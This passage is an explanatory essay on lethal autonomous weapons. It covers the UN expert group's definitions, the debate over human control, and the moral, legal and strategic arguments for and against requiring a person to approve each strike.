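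A second difficulty is that the definition depends on what a system can do. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record before the Group adopted the report that neither the purpose of the design nor the system's main function matters. The radar hunter therefore probably counts because its warhead can kill the radar's crew, even though its target is a machine. A drone like Anduril's Altius is a less clear case. It can complete a mission alone, which brings it within the definition, but its operator makes the final decision on each target, and the definition has an exception for some attacks in which people choose the targets.

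That exception covers a "specific group of targets". CNAS (2021) describes an American missile of the kind it probably exempts. The missile was meant to carry six smaller munitions up to 190 miles and release them over a group of armoured vehicles. People chose the group, and each munition then picked a vehicle within it. But if "anyone in uniform" also counted as a specific group, the people hunter would fall outside the definition. Pakistan's delegate warned of this, according to OhmyNews' *10년 끌다 30시간 벼락치기... AI 살상무기 문턱 낮아졌다* (2026), and several delegations asked for "group of specific targets" instead.

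They did not get it, but the chair's recorded understanding addresses much of the concern. It defines a specific group as one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If people specify only a category and the system decides which members to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous, so the people hunter would stay inside the definition. But this explanation is in the meeting record, not the paragraph itself, so a government could later give it little weight. It also leaves unclear how long a formation remains the same group once its tanks have scattered.

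The chair's explanation may help resolve an older dispute about the word "identify". Varella (2025) reported in *Make It or Break It* that some delegations took it to mean recognising an object that fits a target profile, while others seemed to take it to mean creating the profile. If it means creating the profile, very few weapons would count as autonomous, because people write the profiles for nearly all of them. The chair's explanation implies that a weapon can count as autonomous even if people have specified the characteristics of its targets, which fits only the first meaning.

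### "Control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", but even that phrase was ambiguous. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair asked delegations whether the phrase allowed people to exercise control indirectly, before the weapon selects a target. If it did not, the weapon that hunts radars would fail to meet the requirement, as would the one that hunts people.

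In the adopted phrase, "human" grammatically describes only "judgment", so the "control" could come from a timer or from software that keeps the weapon inside its assigned area. In the debate in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), supporters of the change argued that the old order suggested continuous human supervision. They pointed out that armed forces also control weapons through design, mission planning and the decision to activate them. According to OhmyNews, Egypt's delegate objected that a state might now claim to comply just by fitting a safety device to the machine.

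A sentence that negotiators added during the last week partly answers this objection. Whatever form control takes in a given weapon, people must still "exercise judgement" about which measures the law requires, and then "implement such measures in practice". The radar hunter's timer is therefore not enough by itself. Someone has to decide that two hours and 100 square kilometres are tight enough limits for this place and this enemy, and then set them.

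The ICRC told the meeting that humanitarian law does not necessarily require people to control the weapon directly, but does require them to control its effects in the circumstances of a particular attack. This explains how a commander can meet the requirement with a radar-hunting weapon that nobody steers, by limiting in advance what it can do. Turkey's delegate read the text more loosely, saying that its references to control create no new legal standard and that paragraph 36 lets a weapon act autonomously within mission parameters that a person authorised beforehand.

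The people hunter's commander would have to find measures that made a patrol of several days over a city lawful. There may be none, at least with current sensors. But the text leaves that judgment to the commander and their government, whereas a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would have prohibited the patrol outright.

### Is the phrase too vague to be law?

Many military lawyers object that "meaningful" is too vague for anyone to obey a rule based on it. In *Taming Killer Robots*, a paper from the US Air Force's Air University, Cook calls the standard "useless, and potentially harmful" unless its practical meaning is spelled out. An officer needs to know whether a weapon is legal before launching it, and the manufacturer needs to know years earlier. A vague rule may also hold back careful armies while letting careless ones claim to comply.

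Defenders reply that law often relies on open standards. Negligence law requires "reasonable" care without listing every careless act. The proportionality rule depends on the word "excessive", and no treaty specifies how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify. Courts have made that standard usable. In *Galić* (2003), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Panama's delegate argued in Geneva that human control cannot be dismissed as vague after more than ten years of detailed discussion.

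The reply rebuts the claim that an open standard cannot be law at all, because a standard that settles the clear cases is of some use. Although the accounts above disagree about a lot, most would allow a commander to use the radar hunter in an empty desert but not the people hunter over a city. Cook's own remedy, a test of time, geography and discernment (how well the weapon can tell targets apart), supports the same conclusions.

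The argument is less convincing for cases in between, such as a weapon that hunts tanks for a full day across farmland with a few villages. Tanks are military by nature, but refugees may be on the roads by evening. Judges have worked out what "reasonable" care means over many cases and could do the same here, but courts rarely examine individual strikes and armed forces keep much of the evidence secret, so each government would mostly interpret the standard for itself.

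Uncertainty about which measures are compulsory may matter more than the definition of "meaningful", because two governments could agree on the definition and still disagree about whether the tank hunter needs a time limit. The ICRC told the Geneva meeting that the listed measures set no figures for area or duration, and that all of them must apply to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. Canada's delegate said that the measures were not cumulative obligations. Bangladesh's delegate worried that phrases such as "can limit" would make safeguards optional.

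Negotiators can add numerical limits where an open standard leaves too much room for interpretation, as they did in the CCW's 1996 rules on mines. Those rules require anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to self-destruct within 30 days, with a failure rate of at most 10%. A backup mechanism must ensure that no more than one in a thousand still works after 120 days. These figures are somewhat arbitrary, since a mine is hardly more discriminating on its 29th day than on its 31st, but engineers can design to them and inspectors can check them. A limit on how long an autonomous weapon may search would be just as arbitrary. It would also have to suit very different settings, because a two-hour search would usually endanger more civilians over a busy road than over a desert.

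## Moral and legal arguments for human control

Campaigners, philosophers and lawyers give four main reasons for keeping people in control of the use of force: someone must answer for each death, killing by machine violates human dignity, the law of armed conflict calls for judgements that only people can make, and soldiers sometimes refuse to take part in atrocities. Advocates often combine these reasons. A statement that Human Rights Watch (2026) issued in November with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, for example, cites accountability, unlawful killing and dignity. But a reader can accept one argument and reject another. If engineers one day build a weapon that makes fewer mistakes than any soldier, it would weaken some of the arguments much more than others. Nor do all of them apply to decision-support systems, where a person still approves each strike.

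### Who answers for a wrongful death

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) asks who should stand trial if an aircraft controlled by AI bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. In this scenario, nothing has malfunctioned. The system had complete information about the situation and a reason for attacking, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge.

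Sparrow, a philosopher, argues from two premises. The first is that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the people killed in it. He writes that an army that kills without such responsibility treats its enemies "like vermin", and that the families of the dead are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The second premise is that nobody can fairly be held responsible for deaths caused by a truly autonomous weapon.

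Sparrow considers whether the programmers, the commander or the machine could be to blame. Programmers deserve blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the buyer that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target. A system that learns from experience can also do things that its makers did not predict or encourage. He compares these makers to parents whose children have grown up and left home.

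One option is to hold the commander responsible for what an autonomous weapon does, because the commander took a risk by launching it, much as an artillery officer accepts that some shells will land off target. Sparrow notes that armed forces prefer this option, but he thinks it becomes less fair as weapons become more autonomous, because a shell does not choose its target. If the weapon really does choose, the commander is punished for a decision they did not control.

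Sparrow holds that a machine could be punished only if it could suffer and we would regret its suffering if it turned out to be innocent. Such a machine would be a moral person, and losing it in battle would be as bad as losing a soldier, so there would be little point in sending it instead. He likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders don't fully control them but too young to take the blame.

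The argument covers fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that can go astray. His argument probably excludes the radar hunter, the imaginary drone that searches a fixed square for air-defence radars, just as it excludes artillery.

Critics reply that armies can already assign blame through the chain of command, as Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*. But the legal doctrine of command responsibility does not fit autonomous weapons neatly. Traditionally, it applies when commanders knew or should have known that a subordinate planned a crime, and failed to prevent it or punish it afterwards. In a 2013 UN report, Christof Heyns, then special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, doubted that commanders would understand a robot's complex programming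 well enough to be criminally liable.

A simpler reply is to judge the decision to launch the weapon. The ICRC maintains that a person always makes the decision to attack, whatever technical tasks the software performs, and remains accountable for it. If the commander could foresee that the weapon would bomb surrendering soldiers, it was wrong to launch it. Launching it was also wrong if nobody could predict what it would do, since the ICRC regards using such a weapon as tantamount to firing blind. A person is therefore to blame in both cases. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* goes further and denies that autonomous weapons are morally problematic in principle.

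Autonomous weapons can leave a gap in criminal responsibility. A weapon might pass every test, work as intended for years and then bomb a column of surrendering soldiers. If its commander intended no crime and took no reckless risk, a court would probably acquit the commander, although it would convict a pilot who deliberately bombed the same soldiers.

State liability fills part of that gap. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that the United States has not ratified, a state is responsible for everything members of its armed forces do, and may have to pay compensation for violations. This gives the family some redress even if no individual is guilty. It also seems better than suing the manufacturer. Heyns pointed out that victims would have to bring such a case from a foreign country, often without enough money, and that probably no single person would understand how all the weapon's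 parts interact. He suggested emphasizing state responsibility more, assigning responsibility before any launch, and requiring a review of the recordings after every lethal use.

Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of high enough standing accepts responsibility for whatever the machines do. This deals with the unfairness to the officer, because whoever takes responsibility has volunteered. It does less for the families, who wanted to know why their relatives died, because the volunteer can explain why the army bought the weapon but never had a reason for killing these particular people.

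The remaining gap matters more if such cases are common. Sparrow accepts that every war includes some deaths nobody is to blame for, but he objects to weapons that make this typical. A machine more accurate than any soldier would seldom kill anyone unlawfully, so it would produce few of these cases. His principle would still apply to them, but it would be a weak reason to send soldiers who commit more crimes just because courts can punish them.

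With a decision-support system, there is always a person who can be named as responsible, and Sparrow agrees that human approval avoids his dilemma for the time being. But he also describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to mark other aircraft as friend or foe. If the display is wrong, it's hard to blame a pilot who had to rely on it and had seconds to act. The argument therefore also applies to decision-support systems when the person who approves a strike has no real chance to check it.

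### Dignity, however accurate the machine

In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012), a philosopher of technology, supports a ban partly by comparing these weapons to automated courts. He would reject a program that decided criminal cases even if it made fewer errors than human judges, because he sees due process as the right to question the rules, and how they apply to one's own case, before someone who can understand the challenge. He argues that killing, similarly, can be legitimate only if a person has considered whether this use of force is justified, which an automated process cannot do. He concludes that individuals and states have a duty not to delegate the decision to kill to a machine.

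An obvious weakness of the comparison with courts is that enemy soldiers get no hearing. The law of war allows an army to bomb a barracks while everyone inside is asleep. Asaro can reply that the law still requires the attackers to think about the lives at stake.

Heyns reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. He was willing to assume that robots could obey the law of war and save lives overall, but he still asked whether it was inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, including enemy fighters. He treated this as a consideration that would override all others. It rests on the belief that a human being must make the decision and take responsibility for each life lost. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality", and Lawfare quotes a blunter remark of his, "War without reflection is mechanical slaughter", from the same period.

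But shells and mines cannot grasp the value of a life either, and armies have long used both. Mines support Heyns's case, since he lists this lack of human decision among the reasons states banned anti-personnel mines. Shells are harder to reconcile with the argument. Asaro can say that a gunner delegates nothing to a shell, which lands where the gunner aimed it. But the gunner often knows nothing about the people in the target area, and an officer who orders a barrage on a wood because enemy infantry are probably hiding there has not considered any of their lives individually.

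If dignity requires someone to consider each victim, it rules out most artillery. A commander who studies a stretch of desert before launching a radar-hunting weapon into it would meet the requirement if considering the attack as a whole is enough. Asaro calls for a human decision "in each and every use of force", but that wording leaves open whether a two-hour mission is one use of force or several.

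It is also unclear what a victim gains from being killed by a human rather than a machine. Heyns grants that robots would typically not act out of revenge, panic or prejudice, and that they do not rape. A guard who shoots a prisoner out of hatred can grasp the value of a life, but this does not help the prisoner. Heyns answers that people can also do more than the law requires and show compassion, as when a soldier lets a frightened enemy run away. A machine built only to meet the legal minimum would not do this.

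Philosophers disagree about how much the case against autonomous weapons should rely on human dignity. *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons* puts the dignity objection ahead of the military and strategic ones. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, cites Birnbacher and Pop among the critics of relying on dignity.

Asaro and Heyns both say that better performance is not enough, so the dignity argument would apply even to a machine more accurate than any soldier. But if such a machine killed fewer civilians, banning it would mean that some civilians died so that a person could consider the deaths of others, and the civilians at risk might reasonably object.

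Some of this conflict disappears if the machine may only cancel attacks. Software that aborts a strike when it detects children near the target does not decide to kill anyone, so it is compatible with Asaro's and Heyns's arguments. It would also save some of the lives that an accurate autonomous weapon might save. Asaro wants governments to spend research money on helping people make more ethical decisions.

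The dignity argument also applies to some decision-support systems. Like Roff and Moyes, Asaro does not think it is enough for a person to press a button when a computer prompts them. A person who approves targets without time to deliberate or enough information "may be no better than an automaton", and he considers it irresponsible to design a system that puts people in this position. By his standard, a well-informed officer who spends an hour on one missile launcher has made a human decision, but one who works through a queue of two hundred targets in a morning may not have.

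### Judgements that the law assigns to people

The ICRC's position paper of December 2025 argues from the law of armed conflict rather than from dignity or the problem of holding users to account. The law places its duties on people. Additional Protocol I, for instance, addresses some of its rules on precautions to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". To carry out these duties, people must assess facts that depend heavily on context and that nobody can fully quantify. An autonomous weapon, however, strikes whatever matches a target profile written beforehand. The ICRC concludes that a person must judge whether an attack is lawful in its circumstances.

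Surrender is the clearest example, because soldiers have no single agreed way to do it. Belgium and France interpret a white flag as surrender, whereas Canada and the United States interpret it as a wish to negotiate. To a sensor, a soldier putting down a rifle and raising both hands may look much like one about to shoulder the rifle and fire. A wounded soldier may lie still, wave incoherently in pain or crawl towards enemy lines for help.

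Civilians raise a similar problem, since they lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting. In one of the ICRC's examples, a civilian steals weapons from a military base. Attacking the thief during the theft is lawful if the thief is taking the weapons to help the enemy but unlawful if the thief plans to sell them for personal gain, though a camera would record the same thing in both cases.

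Proportionality also depends on context because a target's military value changes during a war. A bridge may matter enormously on the day enemy tanks are due to cross it and hardly at all a week later, so an amount of civilian harm that was acceptable that day could be excessive later. A strike's value can also depend on other strikes. When loitering weapons attack several radars as part of one operation against an air-defence system, the ICRC allows the commander to value each strike in light of the whole operation, but the commander has to weigh unconnected strikes separately.

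Defenders of autonomous weapons can reply that a commander can make all these assessments before launch. The ICRC accepts much of this. It holds that an attack with an autonomous weapon begins when a person activates the weapon, partly because that is the last point at which a person can assess the attack. That person must then judge every possible strike in advance, taking into account any reasonably foreseeable change, which the ICRC thinks is manageable only under strict limits on targets, area and duration.

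The duty of precaution includes calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful, so according to the ICRC, instructions issued beforehand are not a sufficient precaution alone. Commanders also cannot excuse a failure to stop an attack by saying that the weapon they chose was too fast to stop. If another available weapon would have let someone intervene and spare civilians, the law may require them to use it. The fact that people can exercise judgement before launch is therefore a good argument against banning every autonomous weapon, but a weak one against limiting how long and how widely these weapons can search.

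A machine that recognised surrender better than any soldier would undermine much of the ICRC's case. Heyns observed that people are not always the better judges. A soldier who meets a stranger in a dark street may shoot at once out of fear, while a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. He also reported the view that there might be a duty to use robots if they complied with the law better than people.

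Accuracy would be a less useful measure for judgments of proportionality, because the law sets no figure for excessive civilian harm. Engineers can measure how often software recognises raised hands, but they have no equivalent test for whether it judges harm correctly. It therefore makes little sense to call a machine more accurate than a commander at deciding what is excessive. The machine might be more consistent, but somebody would still have to choose and defend the standard it applied.

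Using a decision-support system does not change an officer's legal duties. The software can help officers base their decisions on timely information from all reasonably available sources, as the law requires, but it cannot make the legal assessment for them. None of the figures Maven uses to compare weapons shows whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive.

### Why the ICRC would ban weapons aimed at people

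The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that attack people, but only restrict those that attack military objects, mainly because a person's legal status can change so quickly. A tank that is a lawful target when the weapon is launched will almost certainly still be one an hour later, whereas a soldier can become protected within seconds by surrendering or being too badly hurt to fight.

Weapons that can't recognise surrender pose a greater legal problem when they are used in large numbers. The law of war forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. If a commander sends a swarm of such drones against an infantry company, they can be expected to keep attacking after some of the soldiers have surrendered. According to the ICRC, this could violate the ban on denying quarter, depending on how the commander uses the swarm. The problem would arise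 even if there were no civilians nearby.

The ICRC's working paper of August 2026 adds two reasons that have little to do with battle. First, police and security forces might acquire these weapons. Human rights law allows them to use force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary, and using a weapon that fires at anyone who matches a profile would probably break that rule. Second, armed groups, criminals and terrorists might obtain or modify such weapons.

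Some weapons treaties already protect people more strictly than objects. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, but there is no equivalent ban on anti-vehicle mines. The CCW prohibits lasers designed to blind people permanently, but armies may still use lasers against equipment. The treaty wording that the ICRC proposed in August follows the mine ban, covering any autonomous weapon designed or used so that the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person triggers it. The wording also covers target profiles that represent people in some other way.

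The ICRC wants states to act soon because armies generally still use autonomous weapons against objects rather than people, so a ban on targeting people would take little away from them. In its position paper, the ICRC notes that states banned blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them, while military powers that already rely on mines have been reluctant to give them up.

If a machine could reliably recognise surrender, the battlefield arguments for human control would be much weaker. The dangers of police use and theft would remain, because even if a weapon correctly identifies armed soldiers in wartime, whoever controls it next can still give it a different target profile.

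### Refusal, and killing with few people

In March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred villagers at My Lai in Vietnam. Hugh Thompson, an American helicopter pilot, landed between the troops and a group of villagers, told his crew to fire on the Americans if they attacked, and arranged for other helicopters to fly the group out. The law of war supports people like him by requiring soldiers to disobey manifestly unlawful orders. If autonomous drones had attacked the villagers, Thompson would have had no troops on the ground to confront.

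The argument from restraint starts with the fact that large massacres have usually needed many people to cooperate. A government that wants to kill 10,000 people with rifles might need hundreds of soldiers to shoot, and others to drive the trucks and guard the roads. Any of them might refuse, warn the victims or testify later. A few dozen technicians might be able to kill as many people with enough drones like the people hunter, which patrols a city and attacks anyone who fits a profile. Heyns counted doing more with fewer personnel among the attractions of unmanned systems. He also warned that states could use autonomous robots against their own populations, and cited the observation that robots do not question their commanders or stage coups.

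*Crimes of Dispassion* argues that autonomous weapons dehumanise the people who use them as well as their targets, because official authorisation and routine gradually erode moral limits. Heyns was also concerned that governments would become more willing to go to war. Fear of dying, of losing loved ones and of having to kill helps keep countries out of war, and sending only machines greatly reduces that fear. Total deaths might then rise because there would be more wars, even if each one killed fewer people.

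The record of human soldiers is a serious objection to relying on them to prevent unlawful killing. Most of the soldiers at My Lai did not intervene, and soldiers also commit crimes that nobody ordered. A machine could even be designed to block unlawful attacks, as the roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed with his "ethical governor".

Even rare refusals can be useful, because a ruler who plans a massacre cannot know in advance which officers will refuse, and that uncertainty is a deterrent. An ethical governor offers no such protection if the ruler's own engineers can remove it. Heyns noted that robots can leave a digital trail, which might make later investigations easier, but the government that sent them would normally hold the records.

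A further objection is that a few people can already kill millions with nuclear weapons. But a nuclear weapon destroys the city along with its inhabitants and invites retaliation from any enemy that also has one. Drones might be far more tempting to use, especially at home, because they could kill selected people and leave everything else standing.

Greater accuracy would make this danger worse. A weapon that reliably hits the people its operator specifies helps an army that obeys the law, but it is just as reliable for a regime that specifies the members of an ethnic group.

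Decision-support systems pose less of a threat of this kind because people still have to approve and carry out the strikes. But the systems may reduce the number of people who could object. Now that Maven has brought the whole process onto one screen, fewer officers may see a strike being planned. Those who do can refuse an unlawful order only if they can tell it is unlawful, which is difficult when all they have is a label and a set of coordinates.

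Human control over each weapon would not prevent a massacre by someone who wanted one. A dictator who launches the drones personally, with full information and a switch to stop them, has all the knowledge, time and power that most definitions of meaningful human control require. A dictator is restrained by needing other people to go along with the plan, and the restraint is stronger when more people are needed. The argument from restraint therefore supports limiting how many armed drones one operator may command, or adopting the ICRC's proposed ban on those aimed at people, more than it supports requiring a human to approve each strike.

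## Arguments against requiring human control

Most opponents of a human-control requirement object to a specific rule, that a person must approve each attack. Few want weapons that nobody controls. Schmitt (2013), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics*, argues against banning autonomous weapons but accepts that such a weapon is "never completely human-free", because a designer or operator has to set its limits. A warship's close-in gun that fires at missiles by itself breaks the approval rule, but the captain decided to switch it on and engineers decided what it may fire at. The ICRC and SIPRI would count both decisions as human control. An argument against requiring approval for each attack can therefore succeed without weakening the case for limits on targets, area and time.

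### Machines that might behave better than soldiers

The best-known argument, made by the roboticist Ronald Arkin, is that a robot could behave better than a soldier under fire. A frightened soldier at a checkpoint who sees a car approaching fast may shoot, because waiting to see whether it carries a bomb could be fatal. Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that a robot could wait, because a commander can accept losing it. It would not feel anger over a friend's death. It might also carry sensors that see through walls, combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and report crimes by soldiers on its own side.

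A machine could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. In 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Schmitt notes that the ship's computers correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew believed it was descending to attack. He concludes that a man in the loop is "not a panacea". The case is good evidence that human approval can fail but weaker evidence for leaving the computers in charge, because a climbing aircraft may still be a warplane, and a loud warning that contradicted the crew might have stopped them from firing.

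To put the advantages of machines into practice, Arkin's laboratory designed an "ethical governor", software that would check every attack a robot proposed and allow it only if the mission's orders required it and no rule of war forbade it. The laboratory tested a prototype in simulation, work that Arkin calls "baby-steps" in *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*.

His evidence about people came from a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq. About 10% admitted mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect, and 17% of each group would have treated all noncombatants as insurgents. More than a third would have allowed torture to save a comrade's life. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely as calmer ones to mistreat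 civilians.

Major General Gale Pollock, the army's acting surgeon general, said when she presented the results that troops who had such thoughts did not act on them (Wood, 2007, *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*). That may be true of torture, but it cannot be true of the 10% who reported misconduct.

Even so, the survey is poor evidence about targeting. It defined mistreatment as stealing from noncombatants, needlessly damaging property, or hitting or kicking someone. A loitering munition does none of these things, but only because it does not search houses or guard prisoners. The figures Arkin cites do not measure how often troops shot the wrong person, which is the error an autonomous weapon would have to make less often.

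Soldiers may also be easier to improve than he supposed. He thought it unrealistic to expect normal people to obey the laws of war in combat, even with training. *Effectiveness of battlefield-ethics training during combat deployment* (Warner, Appenzeller and colleagues, 2011) assessed a course of 60 to 90 minutes in which unit leaders in an American brigade in Iraq used film clips to discuss the treatment of civilians. Before the course, 13.6% of a random sample reported needlessly damaging or destroying private property. Three months after it, 5.0% of a second sample did. The share willing to report a comrade for mistreating a civilian rose from 36.0% to 58.9%. The study had no untrained comparison group, so events in Iraq may explain part of the change, and soldiers who had taken an ethics course may have been less willing to admit misconduct. Still, the results are a reason not to treat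 the 2006 figures as a fixed limit on human conduct.

An army can also remove soldiers' fear while leaving the decision to a person. Someone who operates an armed robot from a distant base is in no danger and can hold fire as easily as an autonomous machine could. Remote control may cause other problems, and Arkin worries that distance makes killing feel unreal. Still, the argument from self-preservation supports taking soldiers off the battlefield, but does not by itself justify handing their decisions to software.

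Schmitt argues against relying on human compassion because emotions restrain some people but drive others to atrocity, as in Rwanda, the Balkans and Darfur. The Rwandan genocide weakens the expectation that people will refuse to kill, since its organisers found many willing killers. However, people who hate could use a machine without hatred just as readily.

Some supporters think an army would be obliged to use a machine that killed fewer civilians than soldiers would on the same mission, because sending the soldiers would mean accepting extra civilian deaths. Arkin writes that there might be a "moral requirement" to use such a machine, and he compares this to Human Rights Watch's position on precision-guided weapons in cities. The American law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman make a similar claim about research. In The New Republic's *Armed Robots*, they admit nobody knows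 how far automation could reduce the harms of war, but argue that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains".

Anderson and Waxman, in *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems*, also answer several of the moral arguments for human control. They care that the weapon behaves lawfully and reliably, whether the "package" is human or mechanical. They would rather hold a whole side in a war responsible than give up a real reduction in deaths to ensure there is always an individual to punish. They reject the worry that safer weapons make governments more willing to fight, arguing that withholding such weapons to restrain politicians treats the soldiers and civilians they would protect as hostages. This is a strong reply for wars that would happen anyway, but it leaves out the people who would die in the additional wars.

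The argument from conduct depends on a machine that nobody has yet shown to exist. Arkin thought robots could surpass soldiers on narrow missions alongside troops, "but not soon and not easily". He supported a moratorium until such weapons could meet international standards, and listed recognising people who are out of the fight among the unsolved problems. Machine vision has improved greatly since then, but no public test has shown a weapon recognising surrender in combat better than soldiers do. Lawyers still disagree about how much to expect from the technology. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller answers critics who find his defence of these weapons too optimistic about technology.

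If someone did build such a machine, the argument would succeed against a rule that people must approve each attack, at least for the tasks the machine did better. A person would still have to choose the war, the mission and the target profile, because skill at recognising raised hands is no evidence that a machine should make those choices.

### Seconds to decide

One argument against requiring human control is that existing weapons can attack too quickly for a person to assess each threat. A sea-skimming missile that appears over the horizon 27 km from a warship arrives in 90 seconds at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 30 seconds at 900 metres per second. A gun that can hit it only in the last 2 km has less than seven seconds to stop the slower missile and just over two to stop the faster one. If twenty attack drones arrive within a minute, an officer has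 three seconds for each. An officer who must approve every shot can either study the screen and lose the ship or approve each shot without studying it, which is the empty approval that Roff and Moyes objected to.

Anderson and Waxman expect the same pressure in air combat. An uncrewed fighter may manoeuvre too quickly for a person to steer in detail, and its weapons would then have to work at the same speed.

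This argument succeeds against the approval rule for defensive weapons of this kind. Even the ICRC's proposed restrictions would permit them, since an incoming missile is military by nature. But a missile cannot surrender, seldom looks like anything civilian, and will hit within seconds if nobody acts. Human targets differ in all these ways. Anderson and Waxman distinguish "machine-on-machine" encounters from infantry fighting in a city, and they call it a mistake to begin the legal debate with the hardest setting. Extending conclusions from the easiest setting, defence at sea, to weapons that target people is equally mistaken.

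An army that opens a bombing campaign largely sets its own pace. Officers have reason to decide quickly about a missile launcher that may drive away within minutes, but a barracks will still be there in an hour. If officers have too little time for each target because the plan calls for a thousand strikes on the first day, the commander can order fewer strikes.

In missile defence, people exercise most of their control before the missile appears. The captain chooses when to switch on the automatic mode and which part of the sky it covers. Engineers can restrict the gun to objects below a certain height, so that it doesn't fire at cruising airliners. Someone supervising the gun may add little control beyond these limits. Anderson and Waxman warn that an operator supposedly "on the loop" may have neither the time nor the independent information to overrule the machine.

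### When the link is cut

Drone crews in Ukraine have found that a drone that needs permission by radio fails once the enemy jams the signal. If every weapon needs permission, an enemy with enough jammers can disarm a whole fleet without shooting anything down. Anderson and Waxman foresaw that an army might respond by removing the radio link from its weapons, which would also make them harder to hack. Schmitt regards tampering as the one real danger of losing control of autonomous weapons, because an enemy who took over a weapon could use it against its owner's troops or civilians.

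How much autonomy the drone needs depends on when it loses its link to the operator. If the operator has already picked a target, the drone only has to keep following it, and a person has still chosen what it attacks. If the operator has not picked one, designers can make the drone fly home, circle until the link returns, or look for a target by itself. Only the last option makes it an autonomous weapon. A drone that flies home abandons its mission, which is a serious problem if troops are relying on it to stop a tank.

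Jamming prevents people from controlling the drone in flight, but they can still set limits before launch. For instance, an army could launch a drone that may attack only tanks, for 20 minutes, along a stretch of front that civilians have left. But an enemy who disrupts satellite navigation can make the drone lose track of the boundary, and at 100 km/h it could fly 33 km in those 20 minutes. The commander would need a shorter timer, a second way for the drone to find its position, or a much larger area without civilians.

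A drone without a link cannot receive an order to call off its attack if a civilian bus drives up. The duty of precaution therefore gives the commander reason to set tighter limits on it than on a drone that can still receive orders. Because the enemy decides when to jam the link, an officer who launches a supervised drone that can carry on without one should judge the attack as if nobody will be able to supervise it.

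### The side that waits for approval

According to the argument from competition, an army that waits for an officer's decision may lose its launchers before it can use them if the enemy fires as soon as software finds a target. Its restraint would also benefit an enemy who may care much less about civilians. The American doctrine of 2026 accepts part of this argument, citing adversaries' progress in AI as a reason why full autonomy may become necessary.

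Anderson and Waxman doubt that a treaty would restrain the states most likely to build these weapons. They expect someone to sell a weapon that attacks anyone who fires a gun in a city, regardless of nearby civilians. The United States would consider it illegal and refuse to use it, but might need faster, more autonomous defences against it. They write that "autonomous and unlawful is easy," but that a lawful weapon for the most difficult settings is hard to build. They add that early legal prohibitions on submarines and military aircraft weakened once these weapons proved useful.

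The argument has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. In the table, higher scores are better, and side A's score comes first.

| | B keeps human approval | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps human approval | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A drops it | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever country B does, country A scores one point more by dropping human approval, and the same is true for B. Both therefore drop it and score 2 each, although they would have scored 3 each by keeping it. The numbers are invented, but any numbers ranked in the same order give the same result. The argument gives a country good reason not to restrain itself alone, but it also shows why both countries could gain from an agreement.

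Any agreement to require human control would be hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they cannot easily tell whether a drone waits for human approval before attacking, because a software update or a new order can quickly change that. A ban on weapons aimed at people, or a limit on how many armed drones one operator may launch, would be somewhat easier to check from wreckage, exercises and battlefield footage, though parties would still be tempted to cheat.

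Competition does not always defeat a ban. Anderson and Waxman acknowledge that the ban on poison gas has survived with considerable success. They also don't propose that the United States copy its rivals' illegal weapons, so they accept that a law-abiding army must sometimes give up an advantage. O'Connell, in *Banning Autonomous Weapons*, contrasts the view that security depends on having the latest weapons with the view that it depends first on respect for law. An army can partly accept both views, in which case the dispute is about how large an advantage it should give up.

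### Flash war

The table omits a danger to both sides in a conflict. Paul Scharre, who helped draft the Pentagon's first directive, calls it a "flash war", in which the two sides' automated systems escalate the fighting before anyone can intervene. The name comes from the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped push American share prices down sharply within minutes before they largely recovered. Anderson and Waxman cite high-speed trading, where automation outpaces human intervention, to argue that such automation is inevitable, while Scharre treats the same example as a warning.

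Two navies might patrol a disputed strait with uncrewed vessels. If a vessel from the first navy jammed a radar to hide its position, the second navy's software could treat the jamming as the start of an attack and fire at the jammer. The first navy's software could then fire at the launcher, triggering coastal missiles that the second navy had programmed to respond to any strike on a launcher. Each rule might seem reasonable to the officers who approved it, but neither navy can test its software against the other's because both keep their rules secret. If each system responds in two seconds and an admiral needs thirty to understand what is happening, the two sides can make fifteen moves before the admiral gives an order.

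After the flash crash, exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and regulators strengthened the rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. In war, no outside authority can undo a missile strike or make both sides stop.

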